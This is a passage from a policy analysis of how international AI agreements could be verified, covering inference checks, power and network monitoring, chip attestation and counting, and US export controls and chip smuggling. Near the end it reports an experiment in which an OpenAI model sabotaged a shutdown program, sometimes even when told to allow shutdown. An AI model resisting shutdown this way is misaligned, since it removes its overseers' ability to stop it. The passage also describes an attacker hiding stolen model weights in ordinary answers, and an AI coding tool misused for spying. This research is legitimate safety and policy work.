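*Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a more determined opponent, an attacker who controls the server and smuggles out the weights by hiding them in ordinary answers through slightly unusual word choices. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the detector cut what the attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent, which would make the theft more than 200 times slower. The false-alarm rate was 0.01 per cent, or about 100 in every million checks, so a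 large service would still need an efficient way to resolve false alarms.

The trusted computer in all three experiments needs a copy of the weights. The alternative, zero-knowledge proofs, is closer to practical use for checking a model's answers than for checking its training. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun and colleagues, proved a single calculation by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. That is fast enough for a spot check but far too slow for checking every answer.

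Newer designs save work by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to a model and send a first message about its calculation. The verifier replies with a random challenge, which the provider must answer. The design also accepts approximately correct outputs, meaning ones that could plausibly have come from the declared model. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites mathematical results that limit how far anyone can reduce the work of verifying certain computations that consult an outside black box, even when nothing has to stay secret.

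### Reading the power meter

Inspectors can measure power use and network traffic without access to the weights or the code. Training tends to keep thousands of chips busy in a regular rhythm, because they all calculate and then exchange results. Serving users produces less regular activity that follows demand. A program can learn from examples to tell these patterns apart. In 2022, the MIT Supercloud project released labelled records of chip and memory use from its computing centre so that researchers could practise this kind of classification. The centre's users had no reason to disguise their work, so the records don't test whether a program could recognise disguised training.

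Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked what power measurements can prove against someone who does. They defined β as the largest amount of hidden computation that a record of power use can't exclude, as a fraction of the declared machine's capacity. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the neutron test.) Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, a type introduced in 2020, gave these results:

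| Situation | Hidden computation, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| Worst case that the power record can't exclude | 1.16 |
| A hostile schedule with the same energy use | At least 0.41 |
| Most restricted case, where the inspector can, for example, re-run the declared work | 0.059 |

The first figure is an upper limit and the second comes from an actual way to cheat, so the most an operator could hide from a power meter alone lies somewhere between them. Hiding either amount would ruin an agreement on training. The same electricity can power different amounts of computation, depending on how the operator runs the chips.

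If the result carries over to large clusters, a site with 10,000 chips could hide the work of 590 even with the best figure, 0.059. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, 590 A100 chips would perform about 5.7 × 10²³ operations. That is more than it took to train GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, but far less than the largest models of 2026 require. Whether 0.059 is good enough depends on the limit that the agreement sets.

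Network traffic carries more information because it shows what went into and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all this traffic as raw evidence for later checks of declared work. A related working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), would combine taps on network cables with rerunning calculations in a secure facility. Both proposals aim to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust equally. But neither can reveal undeclared clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers finding them the part of the problem most likely to become unmanageable as limits fall.

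### Letting the chip sign for itself

Attestation uses a machine's hardware to show what software it has loaded. The maker puts a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, it computes hashes of the software it is about to run, and the chip signs them with its key. The inspector checks with the maker that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If they match, the inspector can trust what this software reports, such as the size of a training run, without seeing the model. The chip also encrypts its data so that the owner of the building can't read or change it.

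Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built such a system for safety tests in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The developer's model and the auditor's secret test questions both go into protected hardware, which releases only the score and a signed statement identifying the model and the test. The prototype worked on common tests with Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had published. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, found that this kind of protection slowed most typical requests to language models by less than 7 per cent, and large models hardly at all.

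These designs usually assume the attacker is a hacker or a dishonest administrator working through software. But people with physical access to the machines have broken trusted hardware. Under an agreement between states, the host has physical access all year and the strongest motive to break the hardware.

An inspectorate could guard the machines with seals and cameras and destructively test random samples for changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a scale of auditing standards whose highest level combines attestation with such tests and short-notice visits. Its creators consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The rival also has to trust the chip's maker, which for most advanced AI chips is an American company. Pakistani officials had the same worry about American warhead locks.

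### Counting what a check gives away

Repeated yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. Suppose an inspector knew that the true mass in a warhead test lay between 0 and 8 kg and could adjust the test's mass limit. By asking each time whether the mass was above the middle of the remaining range, the inspector could narrow it to about 8 grams with ten questions. The Los Alamos limits were fixed for this reason. Daily signed statements that no large training run took place leak information in a similar way, because the day they stop reveals when the run began.

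Daley wants designers of AI agreements to measure such leakage. His goal is *filterability*, meaning the host can check for itself what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. He describes recent research that measured and reduced disclosure in six limited verification tasks. He thinks this research demonstrates a method but doesn't establish that a whole monitoring system could protect its host against a hostile state. Such a state can repeat its questions, combine the answers with satellite images and records of who is hiring, and store them until better analysis becomes available.

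Cryptographers handle part of this by listing in advance everything that a proof may reveal. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for checking commercial AI services, lets a proof reveal whatever these services already tell their customers, including the number of tokens a model used for hidden reasoning. It withholds how the company groups requests on its machines and any running count of requests, from which a customer could estimate how busy the company is. An inspectorate and its host could negotiate a similar list, though it would restrict only the information that passes through the agreed system.

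### When nobody is trying to cheat

| Test | What it used | Who played the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2000 | One real weapon core | Nobody |
| UK–Norway information barrier | Plutonium samples | Nobody |
| NuDiVe, 2022 | A weak radioactive source | Nobody, according to the hosts |
| Neutron comparison, 2016 | Metal cubes | The researchers, with four fakes |
| Re-running training | Small models | Researchers, with known forgeries |
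| Matching outputs | Models of up to 30 billion parameters | Researchers posing as dishonest operators |
| Power measurement, 2026 | A100 chips | A calculated worst case and one hostile schedule |
| Attestation | Llama 3.1 | An assumed software attacker |

An error rate from such a test applies only to the kinds of cheating the test included. If a detector makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials, its true error rate for similar cases is probably below 0.3 per cent. That limit doesn't apply to cheating by a state, which would look for a method nobody had tested. The early records of training runs looked sound until someone set out to forge them, which took only months and didn't require a government's budget. The power study deserves more weight than its discouraging results suggest, because it started from the most a cheat could do.

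The AI experiments use more realistic test objects than many of the nuclear ones. A language model with 30 billion parameters is a working product, while a steel cube is only a stand-in for a warhead. Anyone can also repeat the AI experiments with published models and try to defeat the methods, while tests on warhead parts need a government's permission. But nuclear teams have practised the whole inspection, including the doors, the cart and the lunch break, which caused more trouble at Jülich than the physics did. AI researchers have mostly tested single steps. A complete system, such as the six-layer one that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out, would need similar rehearsals.

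Daley proposes tests in which outsiders try to defeat a method under conditions both sides have agreed on in advance. He wants independent teams to repeat the tests and publish the uncertainty in the results, with a trusted panel handling any results that would help someone cheat. This would make the figures harder to dismiss, but a state could still hold back its best way of cheating for later use.

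A method that is much less accurate against a real opponent than in the laboratory might still deter cheating, since detection chances of 18 to 58 per cent per period were enough in the earlier examples. The host can't rely on averages in the same way, because a single leak may expose a warhead design or a set of model weights. The most valuable laboratory results for the sending state are therefore those that set an upper limit on what the inspector could learn, but researchers have so far measured detection much more often than leakage.

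## Expert assessments of whether AI agreements could be verified

An AI agreement would need many verification methods working together under rules that nobody has negotiated yet. Laboratory tests can show that individual methods work, but whether such a combined system is achievable is a matter of judgement. In 2023, Baker made the first detailed case that it is, working mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. In the system he considers, each chip used for large-scale training would carry a mechanism to help verify its use, such as a log that reveals tampering. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners had declared them and that nobody had altered the mechanisms.

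Baker reviewed the objections that states had raised to nuclear inspections and asked whether an AI agreement would face greater obstacles. He considered an obstacle manageable if states had adopted a nuclear verification system despite a similar or greater obstacle, and that system had worked.

He thinks secrecy passes this test if inspectors can check chips without seeing what runs on them. Operators would still have to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all states have told the IAEA where their civilian nuclear plants are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were.

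To estimate how much inspection would be needed, Baker assumed a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than existed, and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the violation. He estimates that the IAEA checks about 165,000 seals and other items a year, so inspecting the chips would be at most a few times as much work. He warns that these figures are extremely rough.

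The remaining obstacle is the lack of precedents and legal powers. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and states accepted more as they gained experience. In the 1990s, changes that needed only a majority vote came years sooner than those that national parliaments had to ratify. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited AI inspection system whose powers can grow.

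Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems would shrink to ones that states have managed before if someone first develops secure and affordable ways to check chips and states set up the limited system. This is only partly convincing, because he compares the obstacles one at a time and draws his precedents from different agreements. Washington and Moscow disclosed bases that satellites had already photographed, while most IAEA inspections take place in plants with few military secrets. An AI agreement might need both disclosure and inspection at the same sensitive site. Developing the checks is also the hardest part of the problem. Baker acknowledges that nuclear inspectors never had to determine what software was doing, and that AI has no obvious equivalent of the uranium particles that reveal an enrichment plant.

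### What would have to be built

In 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University, started from four pessimistic assumptions. Developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. A plan that succeeds under these conditions should also succeed under easier ones. They reached these judgements:

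| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sending state finds the risk of misuse tolerable | The same |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, on the same condition | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting AI emergencies and responding to them | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computation in data centres | No | Yes |
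| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

To make agreements on data centres verifiable, states would have to install simple, single-purpose verification hardware in their data centres. They would also have to build a data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted, where computers could check sensitive records without exposing them. Weapons remain difficult to verify because they move around and their owners would have to reveal details of how they behave.

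Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China could verify an agreement if either used its full resources as a state to cheat. Inspectors could begin counting chips in declared data centres almost at once and use cameras to check that none were removed. Confirming a chip's location remotely would first require better protection for the secret key inside it.

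Proving that known chips are not training a large model is harder. Operators would have to account for enough of their chips' time that the remainder would be too little for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If a forbidden run needs 20 million, inspectors must confirm what the chips were doing for at least 91 per cent of the time.

One proposed verification aid is a secure processor that sits beside each chip and compares the contents of its memory with the declared work. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. MIRI's March 2026 summary still describes the device as a proposal.

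Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research, but they also think that states could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had the political will, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Access also exposes the host's secrets, so states that signed an agreement soon would reveal more than if they waited for better equipment.

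Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to reduce dependence on any one method. One layer is built into the chips, two use separate equipment such as taps on network cables, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, although engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

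If each of six layers had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 95 per cent of the time. In practice the failures would often be linked, because the host government controls the building, the power supply and much of what happens to the staff. History gives some support for the layers that rely on people. Insiders exposed Iraq's calutrons, the Soviet biological programme and Toshiba's sale of milling machines, but only after years of cheating or after the goods had arrived.

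The assessments broadly agree, but they are not independent. Baker wrote the 2023 paper and led the six-layer study, and Scher is also an author of the Oxford report. Many of the researchers work on making verification possible, so they know the subject well but may be inclined to think the remaining problems can be solved. Their estimates of a few years are for the engineering, and no one has shown that governments would accept the result.

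### Declared chips and hidden ones

Suppose a state declares a million AI chips but has secretly moved 10,000, or 1 per cent, to another site. Inspectors choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. By the rule the IAEA uses for nuclear material, 230 checks give a 90 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²³⁰) of finding at least one chip missing. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total. If the state had moved only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need about 2,300 checks for the same chance.

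The inspectors also have to make sure the host doesn't bring the missing chips back for the visit or present a different chip with a copied number. Baker suggests requiring operators to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it elsewhere.

Even 10,000 chips are a serious loss. That many Nvidia H100s, a type introduced in 2022, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. That is more than outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023.

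Random checks of declared chips cannot detect chips that the state never declared. If the state had another 200,000 undeclared chips, inspectors could examine all million declared ones and find every one in place. To detect the rest, they would have to estimate the state's total from production, sales and import records. If they estimated 1.2 million chips with a margin of error of 5 per cent, the margin would be 60,000 chips, six times the number missing in the first example.

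Baker describes how inspectors could keep such records accurate. Instruments on chip-making machines would measure output, monitors at factory gates would look for undeclared shipments, and inspectors would watch the destruction of old chips. They would also track purchases of machines and materials, in case a state tried to build a secret factory. Chips are easier to track than uranium because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips. But checks on production can't account for chips made before the checks began, so inspectors would depend on old sales records, intelligence and searches to find those.

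Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which they warn may be hard to detect. As a rough benchmark, the six hidden nuclear activities described earlier came to light about three to seventeen years after they began, with a median of about seven. If a secret data centre had the same even chance of exposure within seven years, and the chance of finding it was constant from year to year, that yearly chance would be about 9 per cent. A state that needed two years to build the site and six months to train a model would then face a 22 per cent chance of discovery before it finished. If the yearly chance were 50 per cent, the chance of discovery before it finished would be 82 per cent.

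The true chance could be higher or lower than this benchmark suggests. The nuclear cases include only activities that someone eventually exposed, so they make detection look quicker than it was. But 10,000 H100 chips with their cooling and other equipment need roughly 14 megawatts, at least 140 times as much as the small centrifuge plant Miller described. Satellites can find a building that uses that much power, but it is harder to show from satellite images that the building contains forbidden chips, because many lawful factories and data centres use as much.

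### Limits that technology can outrun

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable AI with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a training run that once took 10,000 chips would take 1,250 after three years. Inspectors would need about 1,840 checks to notice that 1,250 chips were missing from a million, eight times as many as for 10,000. Baker expects the parties to adjust a threshold as algorithms improve, and Harack and colleagues plan for verification in small data centres as well as large ones. These are good responses for some years, but if the trend continued, the rules would eventually cover the computers of universities and ordinary businesses, where inspection would cost more and expose more unrelated secrets.

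A cheat could also divide a training run among several data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each might hold about 5,000 chips. They consider limiting communication between groups of chips an especially promising remedy. Each group would contain, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. A group can run a language model with little outside traffic because text takes up few bytes, whereas groups that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights.

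For example, if a model has 100 billion weights and each weight's update takes two bytes, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. A link that carries one megabyte a second can transmit about 250,000 tokens of text a second, but the exchange would take more than two days, and ordinary training requires many thousands of exchanges. Inspectors could enforce such a bandwidth limit by checking the equipment, without seeing any code. However, the limit could become less effective because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. If they reduced the traffic a thousandfold, each exchange would take just over three minutes.

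A model can also gain abilities after training by doing more computation before it answers. Daley points out that a limit on training would miss these gains. A limit on communication and MIRI's proposal for chips that can run models but not train them would miss them too, because both are designed to let models run. Harack and colleagues would extend verification to the running of models in data centres. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult, since inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model, and they suggest confining the weights to data centres with strong security and close monitoring.

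That suggestion comes too late for weights that someone has already copied, but counting chips still limits what the holder can do with those weights, because running a large model for millions of users takes many chips. This helps where the danger grows with the scale of use, but offers little protection where one copy on a single server would be enough, as it might be for a small group seeking help with a weapon.

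### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley's main objection would remain even if every instrument worked. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a set size and to allow monitoring of it. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. Both countries could continue to develop AI, and each would gain warning of the other's progress.

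The data that provide the warning also reveal other things. A series of reports on chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's computing is. AI improves both kinds of analysis. A state that fears what its rival might infer will release less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

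Coe and Vaynman's model helps show when this would happen. In the earlier example, doubling the military advantage that came with each gain in detection made a deal impossible. Better analysis increases both detection and the advantage, so the outcome depends on which increases faster. Daley doesn't measure this, and it probably differs between methods. A camera in a server room may reveal more each year as software improves, while a device that reports only yes or no can reveal only a limited amount per answer. His argument is therefore a strong reason to choose methods with such a limit, but it doesn't show that better monitoring always makes agreement harder.

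Daley also accepts that his agreement needs a shared interest in avoiding surprise. A country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent would lose by warning its rival, and no verification method can change that.

### The case against any agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for NIPP, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the broadest attack on AI agreements. They expect China to sign an agreement intending to break it. In their view, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not have to. China also trails in chips and leading models, so they argue that a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up.

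One paper argues that meaningful verification is almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could count. It adds that the history of arms control gives little reassurance, since governments saw Germany break the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to respond. It recommends instead that the United States deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools, software and talent, and cites estimates that this advantage would shrink by half in five to ten years. According to a note by the authors, an AI model largely wrote the section containing the verification argument, from ideas that one of them had developed in conversation with it.

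The argument about unequal compliance deserves weight, because unequal compliance would make an unverified agreement worse for the United States than no agreement. But it is also a reason to insist on verification, so it matters greatly whether verification is really almost impossible. The example of the brief and the email suggests that rules on how people use a model would be hard to verify, but it does not show the same for limits on chips or on the size of training runs.

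Dodge and Hochberg rely on controlling chips, since their policy works only if suppliers can track where the chips go. A supply chain concentrated enough to deny China chips should also make chips easier for inspectors to count. But they also describe how chips and access to them leak through current controls, and the same leaks would leave gaps in any inventory. Unlike verification, denial doesn't need China's cooperation. Scher and Thiergart concede that an international agreement might be unnecessary in the short term if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead.

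The Treaty of Versailles and the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile are evidence about enforcement, not detection. An AI agreement would need a response that violators feared, and none of the technical assessments can provide one.

The proposed alternative also has limits. If the advantage fades within a decade, the United States may later want an agreement when it has less to offer. Denial also does not address accidents at home. Dodge and Hochberg cite an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to control the spread of advanced AI, but it is also a reason to worry about systems that American companies build. The choice between their policy and an agreement depends partly on whether a government fears its rival's AI more than a failure of AI built at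 home.

### Safety research that rivals could share

Agreements to share don't have to limit anyone's AI. Harack and colleagues judge them verifiable today, but only where the sending state finds the risk of misuse tolerable. They expect better privacy-preserving tools to help only slightly, and misuse to remain the main obstacle. The risk of misuse was also the main obstacle when the United States considered helping China with warhead safety.

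Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine what a state would expose by cooperating with a rival. They consider four risks: cooperation might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than the sender, reveal other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. The table gives their judgement on four areas of research. Its last column applies lessons from earlier transfers between states and is not part of their study.

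| Area | What the sending state might expose | Their judgement | Could it check the rival's use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Details of chips and data-centre security | Well suited | Partly, where both install the same equipment |
| Safety protocols and standards | Little that the rival does not know | Well suited | Little need to |
| Shared computing and software | Computing power, details of national systems | Harder | Yes, for work on machines it controls |
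| Tests of AI abilities | Weapons knowledge, ways to get more from a model | Harder | Not if the rival tests in private |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research well suited to cooperation between rivals, because a method for confirming the size of a training run does not make the model any better. The two sides can also limit what a method reveals, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. A rival might still hide a flaw in the method that lets it fake compliance, so they suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

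Tests are riskier to share because a good test has to bring out the most that a model can do. Telling a model to think step by step once improved its answers, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A state that shared such a technique might improve its rival's models. A test for help with biological weapons could also reveal which knowledge its designers consider dangerous. Tests for false or biased content are much less risky to share.

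Researchers already cooperate to some extent without waiting for governments. Since 2017, China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American papers on AI safety, although most of these papers have no foreign authors. This collaboration shows that scientists consider some topics safe enough to share. But published results are available to everyone, so it provides little evidence of what governments would share confidentially with a rival.

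Bucknall and colleagues rank areas of cooperation by the risk to the state that shares, but they do not estimate the benefits. The areas with the least risk may therefore not be those where sharing would prevent the most harm. For example, a shared definition of an AI incident exposes almost nothing, but a method for keeping powerful models under control might matter far more to both countries, even though it could also make those models more useful to an army.

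### Sharing chips, access or money

Sharing the benefits of AI raises the same problem with goods and services. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, write that a country can share the resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and expertise, or give access to finished systems, or pass on some of the money those systems earn. Some governments and institutions want to help poorer countries, while others want to win partners or persuade them to follow safety rules.

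These forms leave the sending state with very different amounts of control. A company that runs a model on its own machines for foreign customers to use over the internet can see their requests and cut off their access, which the sender of chips or weights usually can't do.

The inequality from the earlier section on transfers shows how much this matters. Suppose the gain from sharing is 5, the certain loss is 1 and the loss from successful misuse is 50. For an online service, the sender can accept up to a 0.29 chance of attempted misuse if it has a 0.8 chance of detecting misuse in time and can then prevent nine tenths of the loss. The limit falls to about 0.09 for exported chips, where the chance of detection is 0.5 and a response prevents only a fifth of the loss. For released weights, where no response helps, it is 0.08.

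Models offered through online access can still be copied or misused. Dodge and Hochberg believe that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained a model on the answers of Western models, although the providers forbade this. They also describe a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out most of a spying campaign against about thirty targets. Anthropic discovered the misuse, but about four of the intrusions had already succeeded.

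Giving money exposes no technology, and ordinary audits can track it, but a recipient that no longer has to pay for hospitals can spend its own budget on chips. Dennis and colleagues consider sharing basic digital infrastructure and applications for development low-risk and think it can start now. They think more ambitious sharing needs further negotiation because it could spread dangerous abilities or intensify competition.

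Sharing AI could also support verification, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules do, if continued access depended on compliance. But Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use this dependence to coerce recipients, and many recipients want AI that they control. They would prefer chips and model weights to an online service, but the sending state has the least control over how chips and weights are used.

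## What existing AI controls and commitments show

As of December 2026, there is no known binding arms-control treaty on AI with inspections. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence and provides for no inspectors. The closest thing to a track record comes from US controls on AI chip sales, under which one government decides what its companies may sell, sets conditions, and then tries to find out what buyers did with the chips.

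### Licences and visits

Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to sell their most advanced AI chips to China. BIS rates chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

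BIS also sends officials abroad for *end-use checks*. Before a sale, they can visit the buyer to check that it is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. Afterwards, they can look for the goods at the declared address. They need the host government's cooperation, and in China the commerce ministry has to agree to a visit. Under a 2022 policy, if a host government delays a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list that restricts its American trade, and after another 60 days on a stricter one. The host can still refuse, but its companies can then face trade restrictions even if nobody has accused them of anything. The chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections have no such mechanism.

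BIS has few people to make these visits. In 2025, CNAS reported that one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, including Singapore and Malaysia.

The deals with Gulf states rely more on choosing the customer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. American companies are also due to run many of the Emirati data centres, so firms from the supplying country would control the machines. A year later BIS required licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates unless the transaction involved only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

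### What the checks missed

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said members of the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The owner of a Texas firm pleaded guilty.

An indictment made public in New York in March 2026 alleges that three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro sent servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, in a scheme that used dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. The IAEA warns its inspectors about the same trick with nuclear fuel. If the allegation is true, inspectors need to switch on some of the machines as well as count them.

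Prosecutions reveal only part of the smuggling. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate has to extrapolate from the smuggling that journalists and investigators found to the smuggling they missed. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a training run larger than GPT-4's if one developer had them all in one place, but chips that arrive in small lots for many buyers are harder to use that way.

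Suspicions about a company can remain unresolved for a long time, as they have with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Commerce Department investigators began examining it in 2024 (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). In May 2025, they asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but says it never received the formal letter BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to sell to a particular customer. As of 1 December 2026, there were no public charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

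That day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two congressional committees behind closed doors that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, Huang also admitted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there, which he had previously denied. That committee's Republicans said he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks the company had made.

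More than two years after the inquiry began, the public record doesn't establish whether the best-known suspected diversion took place. This is partly because the law often makes a seller's duty depend on what it knows, so a seller that asks its customers few questions learns little that would oblige it to stop. A government may also keep its suspicions secret to protect an investigation or a source. Both parties in Congress now want to know what the US government told Nvidia.

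### Renting instead of smuggling

Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced chips, but they could also use them in a way that looked legal, by renting time on them in other countries' data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ranks of chip importers while demand in China fell. A location check would not have detected this use, because the chips were where their owners had declared them.

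A new American rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

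Exporters are supposed to keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the exporter has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Exporters therefore have less to gain by not asking.

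A customer could still do a lot of computing below the threshold. In 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly seven times as many as were used to train GPT-3. A customer could also rent just under the limit from several operators. The rule counts data centres together only if they are linked to share work, so an exporter would have to know whether a customer had linked them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to consider sending BIS comments on both the threshold and how data centres are counted together.

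BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule had already banned this kind of renting. Many companies had read the earlier wording differently, much as India and Canada had disagreed over the meaning of "peaceful". Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The new rule exempts the systems that shops and social media use to recommend products and posts, so someone has to distinguish this work from other computing on the same kind of chip.

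Host countries may help with verification. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Inspectors could compare these disclosures with Nvidia's sales records, although electricity use alone is weak evidence of what the chips are computing.

### Asking a chip where it is

The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require makers of advanced chips to be able to track them after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections of data centres, statements by companies, and signals from the chips.

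The last of these can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 6-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 600 km away by cable. Southern China is about 2,500 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server. A slow connection can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The method fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine.

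In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, so this is only his account, but Nvidia's later conduct fits it.

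On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software sends data from each server to Nvidia, which can then help BIS confirm the chips' identity and location. It covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections. The company has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

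The software offers cryptographic attestation only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 and H200, the chips in the Justice Department's smuggling case, belong to an older generation. A smuggler can also leave the software off. A missing report would still be informative if every chip sold to a customer had to report, but that depends more on how many chips are covered than on how good the software is. Nobody has published evidence of how well the system finds diverted chips.

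In early December congressional leaders agreed to put the Chip Security Act and two related bills into the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

### What the United States would sell to China

In December 2025, on the day the Justice Department announced its smuggling case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but more and faster memory.

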